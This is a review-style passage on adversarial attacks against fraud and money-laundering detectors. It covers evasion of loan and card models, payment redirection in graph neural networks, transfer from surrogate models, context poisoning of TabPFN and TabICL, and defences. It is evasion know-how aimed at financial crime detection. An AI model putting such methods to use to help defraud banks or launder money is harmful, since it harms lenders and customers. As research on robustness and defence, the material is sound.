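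None of the attacks worked at first because the attack software used the wrong threshold. A model trained on few frauds gives low scores even to suspicious cases, so Cartella and colleagues had set the threshold for rejection at 0.192. The software used 0.5, so it would count an application scoring 0.275 as accepted and stop, although the lender would still reject it. Once the software used the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

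The attacks still succeeded every time when the researchers required valid values and locked four columns, including age and credit history. However, the attacker could still change the status of the applicant's current account, which alone lowered one applicant's score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender may well be able to check that status, so the perfect success rate depends partly on which columns the researchers left open.

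Unlike Lunghi and colleagues, Cartella and colleagues assume that a person might look at the altered application. They picked 10 of the 20 fields as the ones reviewers would mainly check, and measured the size of a change $p$ as

$$n = \big\|\, p\,\big(\alpha h + \beta\,[(1-h)(1-v) + hv]\big) \big\|.$$

For each field, $h$ is 1 if reviewers check it and 0 otherwise, $v$ is its importance to the model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a change to a checked field with an importance of 0.9 counts as 0.95 times its size. If the field is unchecked, the same change counts as only 0.05 times its size. For an unchecked field with an importance of 0.1, the multiplier is 0.45, because changing it would achieve little. The search therefore favors changes to important fields that reviewers don't check.

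The table shows how many checked fields each attack changed in total.

| Attack | Valid values only | With the new measure | With four columns also locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

For the Boundary attack, the measure cut the number of fields per application from about seven to fewer than three. It made much less difference to the other two attacks.

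Cartella and colleagues then tested the approach on a fraud detection system in everyday use. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a surrogate model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction, and it accepted six without human review.

This is the most direct evidence that such attacks can work outside a laboratory, but the sample is small. If the 44 attempts were independent, a success rate between about 6% and 27% would fit the result. The researchers published only the totals, for confidentiality. They don't report how many transactions would have passed after random changes, so it is unknown how much the search helped.

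### Imitating a customer

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, studied an attacker who tries to evade BankSealer by hiding fraudulent transfers among a customer's normal ones. BankSealer profiles customers' spending and ranks unusual payments for investigators. Its developers, Carminati, Caron and colleagues, had reported a detection rate of up to 98%, and a leading Italian bank had deployed a version of it. Some of the developers also worked on the attack.

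In the experiment, the attacker knows how the detector's models work and observes the customer's past payments. Using data from one of Italy's largest banks, the researchers confirmed that imitating these payments is feasible and examined what it costs the attacker.

A thief who avoids detection by imitating a customer's usual payments has to steal slowly. Suppose the customer makes four payments a week of 40 to 90 euros each. A single transfer of 2,000 euros would stand out, but the thief would need 25 payments of 80 euros to take the same amount. Even if he matches her four payments a week, this takes more than six weeks, and she may notice the payments on her bank statement by then.

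In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues later used a surrogate model instead. They note that a bank condenses payments into a few aggregated features, which makes the usual image attacks hard to apply. The attacker therefore designs an actual payment, and the system computes the features from it. According to Lunghi and colleagues, the attacker can train the surrogate on old data or another bank's data if the patterns are similar enough.

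Lunghi and colleagues object that both attacks require malware on the customer's device, which is much harder to arrange than stealing a card. Some detectors also use the payment history of the shop's terminal, so the attacker would have to control that too. They cite earlier research suggesting that most card thieves ignore the owner's habits before their first fraud with a new card.

### Learning from refused payments

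Lunghi and colleagues' own attack needs neither malware nor training data. A reinforcement-learning program receives the known features of each card, chooses values for the features it controls, and then receives only the result of whether the payment passed. It gradually learns which combinations pass, such as which amounts are accepted at which kinds of shop.

The attack was tested on simulated card payments and on a public dataset of real ones. The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejects any payment with an extreme value. A simpler attack, used for comparison, drew its values from a statistical model of genuine payments. Building that model required a sample of such payments. The table gives the share of fraudulent payments that passed.

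| Data and detector | Features the attacker controls | First 300 attempts | First 4,000 attempts | Best imitation of genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, forest | All | 15% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated, forest | Only the payment's own | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, network | All | 72% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated, network | Only the payment's own | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, forest | All | 87% | 91% | 99% |
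| Real, forest | A quarter | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, network | All | 87% | 93% | 94% |
| Real, network | A quarter | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The attacker in the second and fourth rows has no access to the history of the card or the terminal, which makes him the closest match to a thief with a cloned card. The forest already missed 18% of the unaltered frauds in the test data, and the attacker did little better than that. The neural network detected ordinary frauds about as well as the forest but let nearly all of the attacker's payments through, a difference that ordinary test results would not have revealed.

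The averages also don't show how many cards the attacker loses while he learns. Against the forest on real data, a 46% success rate over 300 attempts means 138 accepted payments and 162 refusals. In Lunghi and colleagues' model, a refusal also blocks the card, so he would lose 162 cards to make 138 successful payments. Against the neural network he would lose only about 36 cards.

The columns in the real payment data are mathematical mixtures of the original ones, so Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which columns the attacker controlled. A thief who changed one original column would usually shift many of these mixtures at once. The researchers say the attack does not immediately threaten any real system, because it does not yet handle categories, delayed answers or limits on how often someone can pay.

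### Camouflaged accounts and fraud gangs

Fraudsters in a graph often link themselves to honest users or copy their features, so that averaging over neighbours makes them look more honest. In 2020, Dou and colleagues designed a detector called CARE-GNN to counter this camouflage by learning which neighbours to use.

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2024) tests CARE-GNN and two similar detectors, PC-GNN and GAGA, against groups of fraudsters who work together. Its attack, MonTi, injects new nodes to hide all members of a gang at once. MonTi chooses the features and links of all the new nodes together, and can give some nodes more links than others.

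The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so he plans the attack on a surrogate model. The number of nodes he may add is up to 5% of the number in the gang and its direct neighbours, or 20% on the insurance data, with a cap for unusually large groups. The table shows the share of gang members that each detector classified as honest before and after an attack planned on an ordinary GCN.

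| Dataset | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news articles | 48.0% → 88.4% | 55.6% → 89.4% | 21.7% → 41.3% |
| Spam reviews | 29.8% → 55.6% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 28.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical insurance claims | 16.4% → 18.6% | 16.2% → 19.8% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

The insurance claims are the closest of the three to financial fraud, and there the attack barely affected CARE-GNN and PC-GNN. When the attacker planned and carried out the attack on an ordinary GCN, 99.5% of the fraudulent claims went undetected, so the specialised detectors gave real protection.

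MonTi worked best for large gangs. On the fake news data, when the gang and its neighbours numbered more than 1,000, the attack raised the share of gang members that CARE-GNN missed from 55.0% to 98.7%. For groups of ten or fewer, the share rose only from 48.0% to 58.7%. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat, but the attacker's budget also grows with the size of the group, which may explain part of the difference.

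The attack may also be hard to carry out in practice. In the fake news graph, two articles are linked when several of the same users have shared both, and a new article can have up to about 47 links on average. The gang would therefore need many accounts to share its new articles along with existing ones. In the insurance data, experts defined in advance which claims count as related. MonTi chooses the features and links together, but it does not ensure that a claim with those features would have those links.

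The new nodes did not always need careful design. In one variant, Choi and colleagues copied their features from random existing nodes, and CARE-GNN still missed 78.2% of the gang on the fake news data. Against GAGA, copying features this way removed most of the attack's effect.

### Lower scores with the same label

An attacker can also make a detector less certain without changing its answer. This affects the detector's *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example of a fraudster who lowers his fraud score from 99% to 60% by adding links to both honest and fraudulent accounts. The detector still labels him a fraudster.

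Earlier attacks of this kind, on images, reduced the gap between the two most probable classes. With three classes, that could produce probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, which still nearly rules out the third class. Dang and colleagues instead push all the classes towards equal probability. Fraud detection has only two classes, so both approaches push each class's probability towards 50%.

The attack must stop before the label changes. If $p_m$ is the probability of the predicted class and $p_n$ that of the runner-up, Dang and colleagues estimate from the gradient whether changing the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ would keep the predicted class ahead:

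$$p_m - p_n + \frac{\partial (p_m - p_n)}{\partial \mathbf{A}_{ij}}\,\Delta \mathbf{A}_{ij} > 0.$$

If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the gap is 0.80. A link that reduces the gap by about 0.60 leaves the probabilities at about 60% and 40%, while one that reduces it by 0.90 would flip the label. Because these reductions are only estimates, the attack also restores the label after an accidental flip and explores several sequences of changes instead of always making the best next change.

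The researchers tested five calibration methods on four real datasets. The attack made the confidence scores much less reliable without changing accuracy, but the attacker had full access to the model.

Whether a drop to 60% helps a fraudster depends on how the bank uses the score. If the bank automatically blocks accounts above 90% and sends the rest to investigators, he gains time. If investigators see only the 200 highest scores, they may never look at his account. With a threshold like the 0.192 in Cartella and colleagues' experiment, his score would still be far above it. PR-AUC would fall if his score dropped below those of honest accounts, because it depends on how accounts are ranked.

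### Why repeated payments need a different matrix

The attacks on graph structure described so far treat a link between two accounts as either present or absent. But one account may pay another many times. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, report that in the money-laundering data they used, over 91% of payments went from one account to another that it paid more than once.

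Suppose account A pays B twice, 300 euros and then 700, and B pays C once. An adjacency matrix has one entry for A and B, so it can't represent an attack that redirects the first payment and leaves the second alone. An incidence matrix has a row for each account and a column for each payment, with −1 for the sender and +1 for the recipient:

$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

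To send the first payment to C instead, the attacker moves the +1 in the first column from the second row to the third. The second payment doesn't change, and each payment keeps its own amount and time.

Software for such graphs normally reads a list of payments, which provides no gradient with respect to the graph's structure. Heijmans and colleagues therefore rewrote the calculations of two graph neural networks, Multi-GIN and Multi-PNA, in terms of this matrix. During the search, each payment $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of being redirected, and each possible new recipient $i$ gets a share $Q_{ji}$ of that probability. The matrix contains $1 - p_j$ for the original recipient and $p_j Q_{ji}$ for each new one. If $p_j = 0.4$ and two possible new recipients have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the three entries are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

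From there, the search works like projected gradient descent on an ordinary graph, and a version based on PR-BCD can run on large networks.

### The penalty on changed cycles

Money that returns to its sender is a common sign of laundering. A bank could count how often two accounts pay each other, or how often money passes around three accounts in a circle, and notice if these totals suddenly changed. Heijmans and colleagues added a penalty for such changes:

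$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} = \frac{1}{n(C-1)} \sum_{c=2}^{C} \left( \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\phi(\mathbf{A})^c) - \mathrm{Tr}(\phi(\mathbf{A}')^c)}{c} \right)^2, \qquad C = 3.$$

Here $n$ is the number of accounts, and $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{A}'$ hold the number of payments between each pair before and after the attack. $\phi$ limits each entry to at most 1, so that ten payments between two accounts don't count as ten cycles. The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and the diagonal of $\mathbf{A}^c$ counts the routes of $c$ payments that end where they began. Dividing by $c$ avoids counting the same cycle once for each account it could start from. The researchers stop at $c = 3$ because longer routes may visit the same account twice.

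If A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, the three accounts form one cycle of three and no cycles of two. If the attacker makes C pay B instead of A, the cycle of three disappears and a cycle of two appears. Both counts change by one, so the penalty is $(1 + 1)/(3 \times 2)$, or about 0.33.

Heijmans and colleagues tested this on artificial graphs of 8,192 nodes, where the model had to detect 11 patterns such as cycles. Redirecting 10% of the payments lowered the average PR-AUC from about 99% to 79.5%. With a small weight on the penalty, the totals changed much less, but the PR-AUC still fell to 80.4%. Larger weights mainly weakened the attack.

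The penalty compares totals for the whole graph, so an attacker can break one cycle and create another elsewhere without being penalized. Heijmans and colleagues also say that monitoring other statistics could still reveal the attack.

These tests again raise the problem that an attack can change the correct label. If an attack breaks a cycle, the label "in a cycle" may no longer be correct for a node that belonged to it. Scoring still uses the original labels, so part of the fall in PR-AUC may come from counting correct answers about the altered graph as errors.

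### Launderers who redirect their own payments

For the main test, Heijmans and colleagues used two synthetic datasets from IBM with 5.1 million and 6.9 million transactions. About one transaction in 1,000 is illicit in the first, and one in 2,000 in the second. The attacker may redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts that send or receive at least one illicit payment in the data. He can't change a payment's sender, amount or time, or add or remove payments.

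This limit avoids the problem with the labels, because a redirected payment still moves dirty money between criminals. The researchers didn't use the cycle penalty in this test.

With Multi-GIN, the attack lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value when the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments. When the attacker redirected 5% or fewer, the drop was less than 5% on both datasets. The first dataset's test period contains 1,611 illicit payments, so 5% is about 80 payments and half is about 800.

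As a baseline, the researchers redirected the same number of illicit payments at random, under the same limits. They sampled 50 versions with each method and kept the most harmful from each. Random changes did much less damage, so most of the effect came from choosing the right payments and recipients.

The result also depends on the model. Against Multi-PNA, redirecting half of the illicit payments lowered PR-AUC by about 3% on the first dataset, barely more than the 2% drop from random changes. On the second dataset, PR-AUC fell by about 24%, compared with 4% for random changes.

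The damage was far greater when the attacker was not limited to criminal accounts. An attacker who could redirect 10% of all payments to any account lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70% across four datasets. On the first dataset, 10% is about 86,000 payments, most of them between honest people. Redirecting payments at random lowered PR-AUC by 19% to 64%, so much of the harm from an attack on this scale requires no search.

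Adversarial training helped in the realistic setting. Heijmans and colleagues continued training Multi-GIN on graphs in which the attack had redirected 20% of the illicit payments. Even when the attacker then redirected 50%, PR-AUC fell only about as much as the original model's had under random changes. Performance without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

The attacker still has unusual powers. He knows the bank's model, including its parameters, and all the transactions it takes as input. Heijmans and colleagues call the assumption about the model a worst-case simplification. The attacker also coordinates every criminal account in the data, 6,357 of them in the first dataset, as if all launderers belonged to one organisation.

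The limits also do not cover account balances. Suppose A sends 10,000 euros to B, and B passes it to C. If the attacker redirects A's payment to D, B's payment to C remains in the data, although B may no longer have the money to make it. A real launderer would have to change B's payment as well.

Real launderers may know something simpler, such as the amount above which a bank raises an alert. If they do, their payments should cluster just below that amount. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) examined whether launderers know these thresholds. Heijmans and colleagues cite it for the claim that criminals often arrange payments to avoid detection.

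### What the test data leave out

Researchers who use synthetic data know every crime in it because their program created them all. A bank knows only the frauds that it or its customers discovered, and it may still have a successful evasion recorded as an honest payment. Labels in social networks have a similar gap. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan criticise a dataset that treats deleted accounts as fake and surviving ones as real, because the most skilful fake accounts survive.

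Simulated criminals also follow the patterns the program's designers thought of. A detector that learns these patterns may look accurate and then fail on a scheme the designers didn't include. An attack may also succeed by disrupting a pattern that matters less in a real bank's data.

Anonymised data contain real behaviour, but researchers have to guess which columns a thief could control. The real card payments that Lunghi and colleagues used are also old, dating from September 2013.

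None of the public datasets records how a bank would respond to an attack. After a few odd payments, the bank might call the customer, block the card or add a rule by hand. A bank could replay altered payments through its own system with the full customer history, but it would still have to simulate the fraudster's next move.

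## Do attacks built on one model work on another?

An attacker who practises on a surrogate is a danger to a bank only if his attacks transfer. Suppose a share $q$ of the payments that fool his surrogate also fool the bank, and the bank blocks the card after each refusal. For each payment that passes, he loses on average

$$\frac{1-q}{q}$$

cards. If $q$ is 80%, he loses one card for every four successful payments. If it is 10%, he loses nine cards for each success.

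Papers measure the transfer rate as a share of either the rows that fooled the surrogate or all the rows attacked. If an attack on 100 rows fools the surrogate on 50, and 40 of those 50 also fool the bank's model, the transfer rate is 80% by the first measure and 40% by the second.

### From Nettack's surrogate to other graph models

Nettack always depends on transfer, because it chooses its changes on a surrogate model, a linearised GCN, and then applies them to another model. Fooling an ordinary GCN is a weak test of transfer because it is so similar to the surrogate. Zügner and colleagues also tested two less similar models, Column Network (CLN), which is another type of GNN, and DeepWalk. DeepWalk ignores node features and labels and describes each node by numbers learned from random walks along the edges. A logistic regression then classifies the nodes from those numbers. The table gives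 the share of targets that each model still classified correctly.

| Attack | CLN, Cora-ML | CLN, Citeseer | CLN, PolBlogs | DeepWalk, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Citeseer | DeepWalk, PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% | 92% | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Random edges to other classes | 52% | 52% | 56% | 46% | 38% | 30% |
| Nettack, direct | 17% | 20% | 47% | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Nettack, influencer | 68% | 54% | 62% | 59% | 48% | 91% |

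The direct attack hurt DeepWalk about as much as it hurt the GCN, although DeepWalk works quite differently from the surrogate. Random edges did much less damage, so the choice of edges mattered. The attack hurt CLN less. On PolBlogs, random edges alone cut the share of target nodes CLN classified correctly to 56%, and Nettack cut it to 47%, so most of that damage didn't depend on the surrogate.

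The influencer attack transferred less well. On PolBlogs, DeepWalk even classified more targets correctly after it than before, which the paper doesn't explain.

In all these tests, the models trained on the altered graph, so the figures describe poisoning.

### Other GNNs and graph transformers

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) tested transferred evasion attacks on Cora-ML. When the attack changed 5% of the edges, a GCN's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 76.0%, and at 20% it fell to 62.1%. APPNP, a GNN that classifies each node from its own features and then spreads the predictions along the edges, fell from 86.3% to 78.0% and 64.4% at the same two levels. At 20%, both did worse than a network that ignores edges, which scored 65.0%.

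Attacks transfer best between similar models. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) computed four attacks on a GCN and reused them on SGC, a GCN without the non-linear functions. The GCN's accuracy on Cora was 63% to 73% under these attacks, and SGC's was only two or three points higher under each one.

Robust models can also share weaknesses. Some GNNs use an $\ell_1$ penalty to limit the influence of unusual neighbours. The 2023 paper on unbiased aggregation found that attacks computed on other GNNs of this kind hurt them most. Attacks computed on the paper's own robust network worked better against other robust models than against undefended ones. A defended model that withstands attacks computed on an ordinary GCN may therefore fail against attacks computed on a model more like itself.

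*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared several GNNs as both sources and targets of transferred attacks. Attacks transferred best from networks with attention, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Attention networks and APPNP were the hardest targets to fool, and the GCN was easy to fool. In the Cora-ML test, though, APPNP lost nearly as much accuracy as the GCN.

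For whole-graph classification, *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) reports that attacks built on a GCN transfer strongly to other GNNs on four datasets. But on one of them, NCI-H23, the accuracy of three target models started near 95% and fell by at most about half a percentage point.

In a graph transformer, each node can use information from many others, including distant ones, and the model learns how much weight to give each. The edges are partly represented by computed features, such as the distance between two nodes, and gradients can't always pass through these computations. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) replaced such steps with smooth approximations in five architectures and attacked each one directly. Some were even more fragile than ordinary GNNs. Because these attacks used each model's own gradients,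 they don't show whether edge changes chosen to fool a GCN would also fool a transformer.

### Smooth networks and stepped trees

On tabular data, the surrogate and the target may differ even more, because a neural network's score changes gradually while a tree's score jumps at thresholds. Suppose a bank's tree flags payments above 100 euros, and the attacker's network has learned from similar payments to flag those above 101.50. An attack that starts at 103 euros and stops as soon as it fools the network might end at 101.40, which the tree still flags. If the attacker continues to 99 euros, the payment passes both models. The attacker can use the network's slope to tell whether to raise or lower the amount, but can't learn the tree's exact threshold from it.

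An attack computed on trees may transfer less well to a neural network. It can succeed on trees by moving the values in several columns just across their split thresholds, but such tiny changes barely affect the network's smooth score.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found a similar asymmetry on images of handwritten digits. A decision tree misclassified between 47% and 89% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were built on. A deep neural network was the hardest to fool.

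Attacks on a neural network transferred well to a random forest in a loan experiment. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) altered loan applications to show customers what would change a bank's decision. Of the altered applications that changed the network's decision, 86.1% also changed the decision of a random forest with 100 trees. But both models were trained on the same data, and the test used only applications on which they originally agreed.

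### Models that read labelled rows as context

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are trained once on a large collection of artificial tables and can then make predictions for tables they have never seen. The user supplies labelled rows, called the context, along with the row to classify, and the model predicts the label without further training. An attacker can build a surrogate the same way, which is more convenient than training and tuning a model.

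Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that TabPFN's predictions closely follow a weighted vote over the labels in the context. If two fraudulent rows have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and an honest row has 0.1, the vote gives a 90% probability of fraud. An attacker has to alter the payment so that most of the weight moves to honest rows. TabICL's predictions closely match a different rule, which averages the model's internal descriptions of each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

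The study also compared TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, on 49 datasets. The researchers altered the data in eight ways, mostly by changing the context, and trained XGBoost on the same altered rows. This measures how well each model performs with damaged data, not evasion or transfer. The table shows the results for four of these changes.

| Change | TabPFN | XGBoost | Difference in points (95% interval) |
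|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.8% | +2.6 (1.0 to 4.7) |
| Extra noisy rows | 84.5% | 82.1% | +2.4 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| Labels flipped on the most central rows | 82.8% | 78.2% | +4.6 (3.0 to 6.6) |
| Values replaced by their ranks | 75.6% | 73.7% | +2.0 (−1.4 to 5.1) |
| Strong patterns weakened, weak ones amplified | 79.6% | 75.8% | +3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) |

TabPFN had the higher average accuracy throughout, but it was already ahead on clean data. It lost less than XGBoost when labels were wrong, and slightly more when ranks replaced the values. The interval for the rank comparison includes zero, so that comparison doesn't establish which model is better.

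### Evading TabPFN and TabICL

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked both models with CAA, the rule-obeying combination of CAPGD and MoEvA2, in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*. The attacker knew the model and its context. They measured accuracy only on the class that matters most, as in the earlier tests of CAA.

TabPFN's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 9.0% on Lending Club loans, from 97.1% to 25.2% on phishing addresses, and from 70.7% to 30.8% on intensive-care patients. TabICL's fell to 10.2%, 20.2% and 30.5% on the same datasets. Djilani and colleagues conclude that these two foundation models are much more vulnerable than specialised ones. This is true compared with STG, the most robust network tested, but XGBoost did about as badly, with 10.3%, 16.3% and 35.7%. On the phishing data, extending the attack's search from 50 to 200 generations more than halved the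 accuracy of both foundation models.

They then submitted the altered rows to other models. The table shows each target's accuracy before and after an attack computed on TabPFN.

| Target | Lending Club loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6% → 30.8% | 95.9% → 82.2% | 49.3% → 29.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 32.7% | 97.4% → 53.1% | 80.4% → 57.3% |
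| RLN | 68.1% → 24.7% | 94.4% → 81.3% | 77.5% → 76.0% |
| TabNet | 67.5% → 30.4% | 93.4% → 70.5% | 79.7% → 47.4% |
| TabTransformer | 70.2% → 50.2% | 93.6% → 66.4% | 75.5% → 72.3% |
| VIME | 67.1% → 47.5% | 92.5% → 93.8% | 72.3% → 69.2% |
| STG | 66.0% → 65.0% | 93.3% → 90.0% | 77.6% → 76.5% |

Djilani and colleagues report that these attacks transfer to trees and, to a lesser extent, to neural networks. The results on the patient data mostly fit this description, except for TabNet. But on the loan data, RLN and TabNet lost about as much accuracy as the trees. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) had compared TabTransformer, RLN and VIME on the same loan data and found that TabTransformer was the hardest to fool with transferred rows.

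Some ordinary networks were better surrogates than the foundation models. On the loan data, rows altered to fool VIME cut the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while attacking the forest directly cut it only to 27.5%. CAPGD needs gradients, which a forest doesn't provide, so the direct attack could use only MoEvA2, and much of the forest's apparent robustness came from that weaker search. Rows altered to fool the forest left VIME with 53.4% accuracy, which fits the expectation that attacks transfer better from networks to trees than from trees to networks. On the phishing addresses, attacks on either model transferred poorly to the other.

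The two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, didn't always share errors either. On phishing addresses, adversarial rows built on TabPFN reduced TabICL's accuracy only to 67.2%, while rows built on RLN reduced it to 17.5%, slightly lower than attacking TabICL directly did.

### When the attacker has different context rows

A real attacker might use the same foundation model as the bank but not know its context. Djilani and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker's copy either a tenth of the target's context or 10,000 rows from the same training data. On the loan data, TabPFN kept 46.0% accuracy when the attacker had a tenth of the context, 32.6% with the 10,000 rows, and 9.2% with the exact context. On the patient data, the figures were much closer, at 36.9%, 35.4% and 30.8% respectively.

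Keeping the context secret can therefore reduce the damage, but the amount of protection varies between datasets. Even the attacker with less data had rows from the bank's own context, which an outsider may not be able to get.

### Replacing the context with attacked rows

Ordinary adversarial training changes a model's weights. Djilani and colleagues propose changing the context instead:

$$\min_{\delta^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(h(x+\delta \mid X_c+\delta^*, Y_c, \theta),\, y\big)\right].$$

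Here $X_c$ and $Y_c$ are the context rows and their labels, and $\theta$ is the model's fixed weights. The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ to a new row, and the defender chooses the changes $\delta^*$ to the context.

The defender splits the context into five parts and attacks the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context. The defender then puts the altered rows back with their correct labels and moves on to the next part, repeating the process for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the clean version of the row, so the changes don't build up. When the context contains an altered fraudulent payment labelled "fraud", a new payment disguised in the same way may resemble it and get the same label.

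The table compares accuracy under CAA for this defence and for ordinary adversarial training of the weights. The attack used to build each defence is in brackets.

| Model and defence | Loans | Phishing | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, none | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFN, weights (CAA) | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFN, context (CAPGD) | 14.7% | 25.9% | 42.5% |
| TabPFN, context (CAA) | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
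| TabICL, none | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, weights (CAA) | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, context (CAPGD) | 20.8% | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| TabICL, context (CAA) | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Using CAA to replace context rows gave the best result in every case and changed accuracy on clean rows by less than one point. The version built with CAPGD was much weaker than a quick test with CAPGD alone would suggest. On phishing addresses, TabPFN's accuracy with this version was 94.7% under CAPGD but only 25.9% under CAA.

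Some specialised networks still did better after adversarial training. On the loans, RLN kept 63.0% accuracy under CAA and TabTransformer kept 69.9%. On phishing addresses, however, both kept about 53%, less than either foundation model with the best context defence. The final test allowed larger changes than the defence had used (a budget of 0.5 instead of 0.3), but the test and the defence both used CAA, so a different attack might do more damage.

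### Transferred attacks and random noise

A model may also make mistakes because any change of that size causes errors, whether or not the attacker used a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared attacked rows with unaltered ones, which can't separate this effect from transfer. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) added a control that changed every column by a random amount within the same budget.

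The researchers tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network-intrusion datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. For each model, they trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to imitate its probability outputs. They then attacked the surrogate with a version of projected gradient descent and submitted the altered rows to the real model. Each of the five runs used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and the attack started only from rows the real model had classified correctly. The surrogate's predictions matched the real model's on about 98% to 99% of clean rows.

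On N-BaIoT, with a budget of half a standard deviation per column, the attack built on the surrogate changed XGBoost's prediction for 64.7% of rows, while noise changed it for 26.1%. The largest gap between the attack and noise on this dataset was 54.3 points, for TabPFN at a budget of 0.30.

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack fooled TabICL more often than noise did, by 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05 but only 0.6 points at 0.50. At the larger budget, the attack's success rate alone would have made the surrogate look far more useful than it was.

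Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every column and didn't enforce any feasibility rules, so many of the altered rows may describe network traffic that no one could send. To train the surrogate, the attacker also needed the real model's probabilities, which a fraudster who sees only whether payments are accepted or refused wouldn't have.

The same paper tested poisoning the context. Altering ten of the 2,000 rows made the foundation models classify more than 95% of malicious rows carrying a chosen trigger as benign.

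### Comparison with images

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that in image research, examples meant to cause any wrong label transfer easily to other models, but those meant to cause a particular wrong label rarely produce that label on another model. A fraudster usually needs only the first kind, because a detector with two classes can give only one wrong label.

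The same review mentions that attacks may transfer because different models learn the same fragile patterns from a dataset. This fits the loan results, where attacks worked better when the attacker had the target's exact context. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats transfer between models with the same architecture but different training data as easier than transfer between architectures. Someone attacking a bank's model may have to build the attack on a model that differs in both architecture and training data.

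Transferred attacks can also do a similar share of the damage on tabular data and images. In Mądry and colleagues' image test, an attacker without access to the model did about 56% as much damage as one with full access. On the loans, attacks transferred from TabPFN to XGBoost did 61% as much damage as direct attacks, and the figures were 55% on phishing addresses and 52% on patients. But the share varies widely between pairs of models. Against STG on the loans, it was only about 7%.

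*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers have also used transfer against deployed image classifiers. The closest equivalent for fraud detection is Cartella and colleagues' small test on a production system.

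## Do defences of graph neural networks hold?

Most of the well-known defences protect much less than originally reported. When researchers tailored attacks to seven of them, almost half did worse than an ordinary, undefended GCN. Adversarial training has held up better on nodes the model had not seen before, and randomised smoothing can guarantee that some predictions stay the same when a few edges change. Nearly all the evidence comes from citation graphs and similar academic data.

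### Removing or reweighting edges

Attackers mostly add edges between nodes of different classes, and such nodes often have different features. The simplest defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before the GNN processes the graph. Jaccard-GCN compares the words in the abstracts of two linked papers. If each abstract contains four of the recorded words and they share two, they contain six distinct words in total, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Jaccard-GCN deletes the edge if the similarity is below a threshold.

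GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network. In every layer, it computes the cosine similarity of linked nodes, filters out edges with low similarity, and smooths the result from one layer to the next. For a node with features (1, 0), an injected neighbour with features (−1, 2) has a cosine similarity of −0.45, so the filter would drop the edge, but it would keep the edge to a neighbour from the wrong class with features (0.9, 0.1), whose similarity is 0.99.

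SVD-GCN uses only the edges. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the few strongest patterns in the graph and discards the rest. Suppose a graph has two separate groups of three nodes, with every node linked to itself and to the others in its group. Two patterns describe this graph completely. If an attacker adds one edge between the groups, the best two-pattern approximation gives that edge a weight of 0.57 instead of 1. With groups of ten nodes, the weight drops to 0.19.

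Pro-GNN learns a cleaned graph $S$ while it trains the network. It alternates between improving the network's parameters $\theta$ and adjusting the weight of every edge, to make a sum like this one small:

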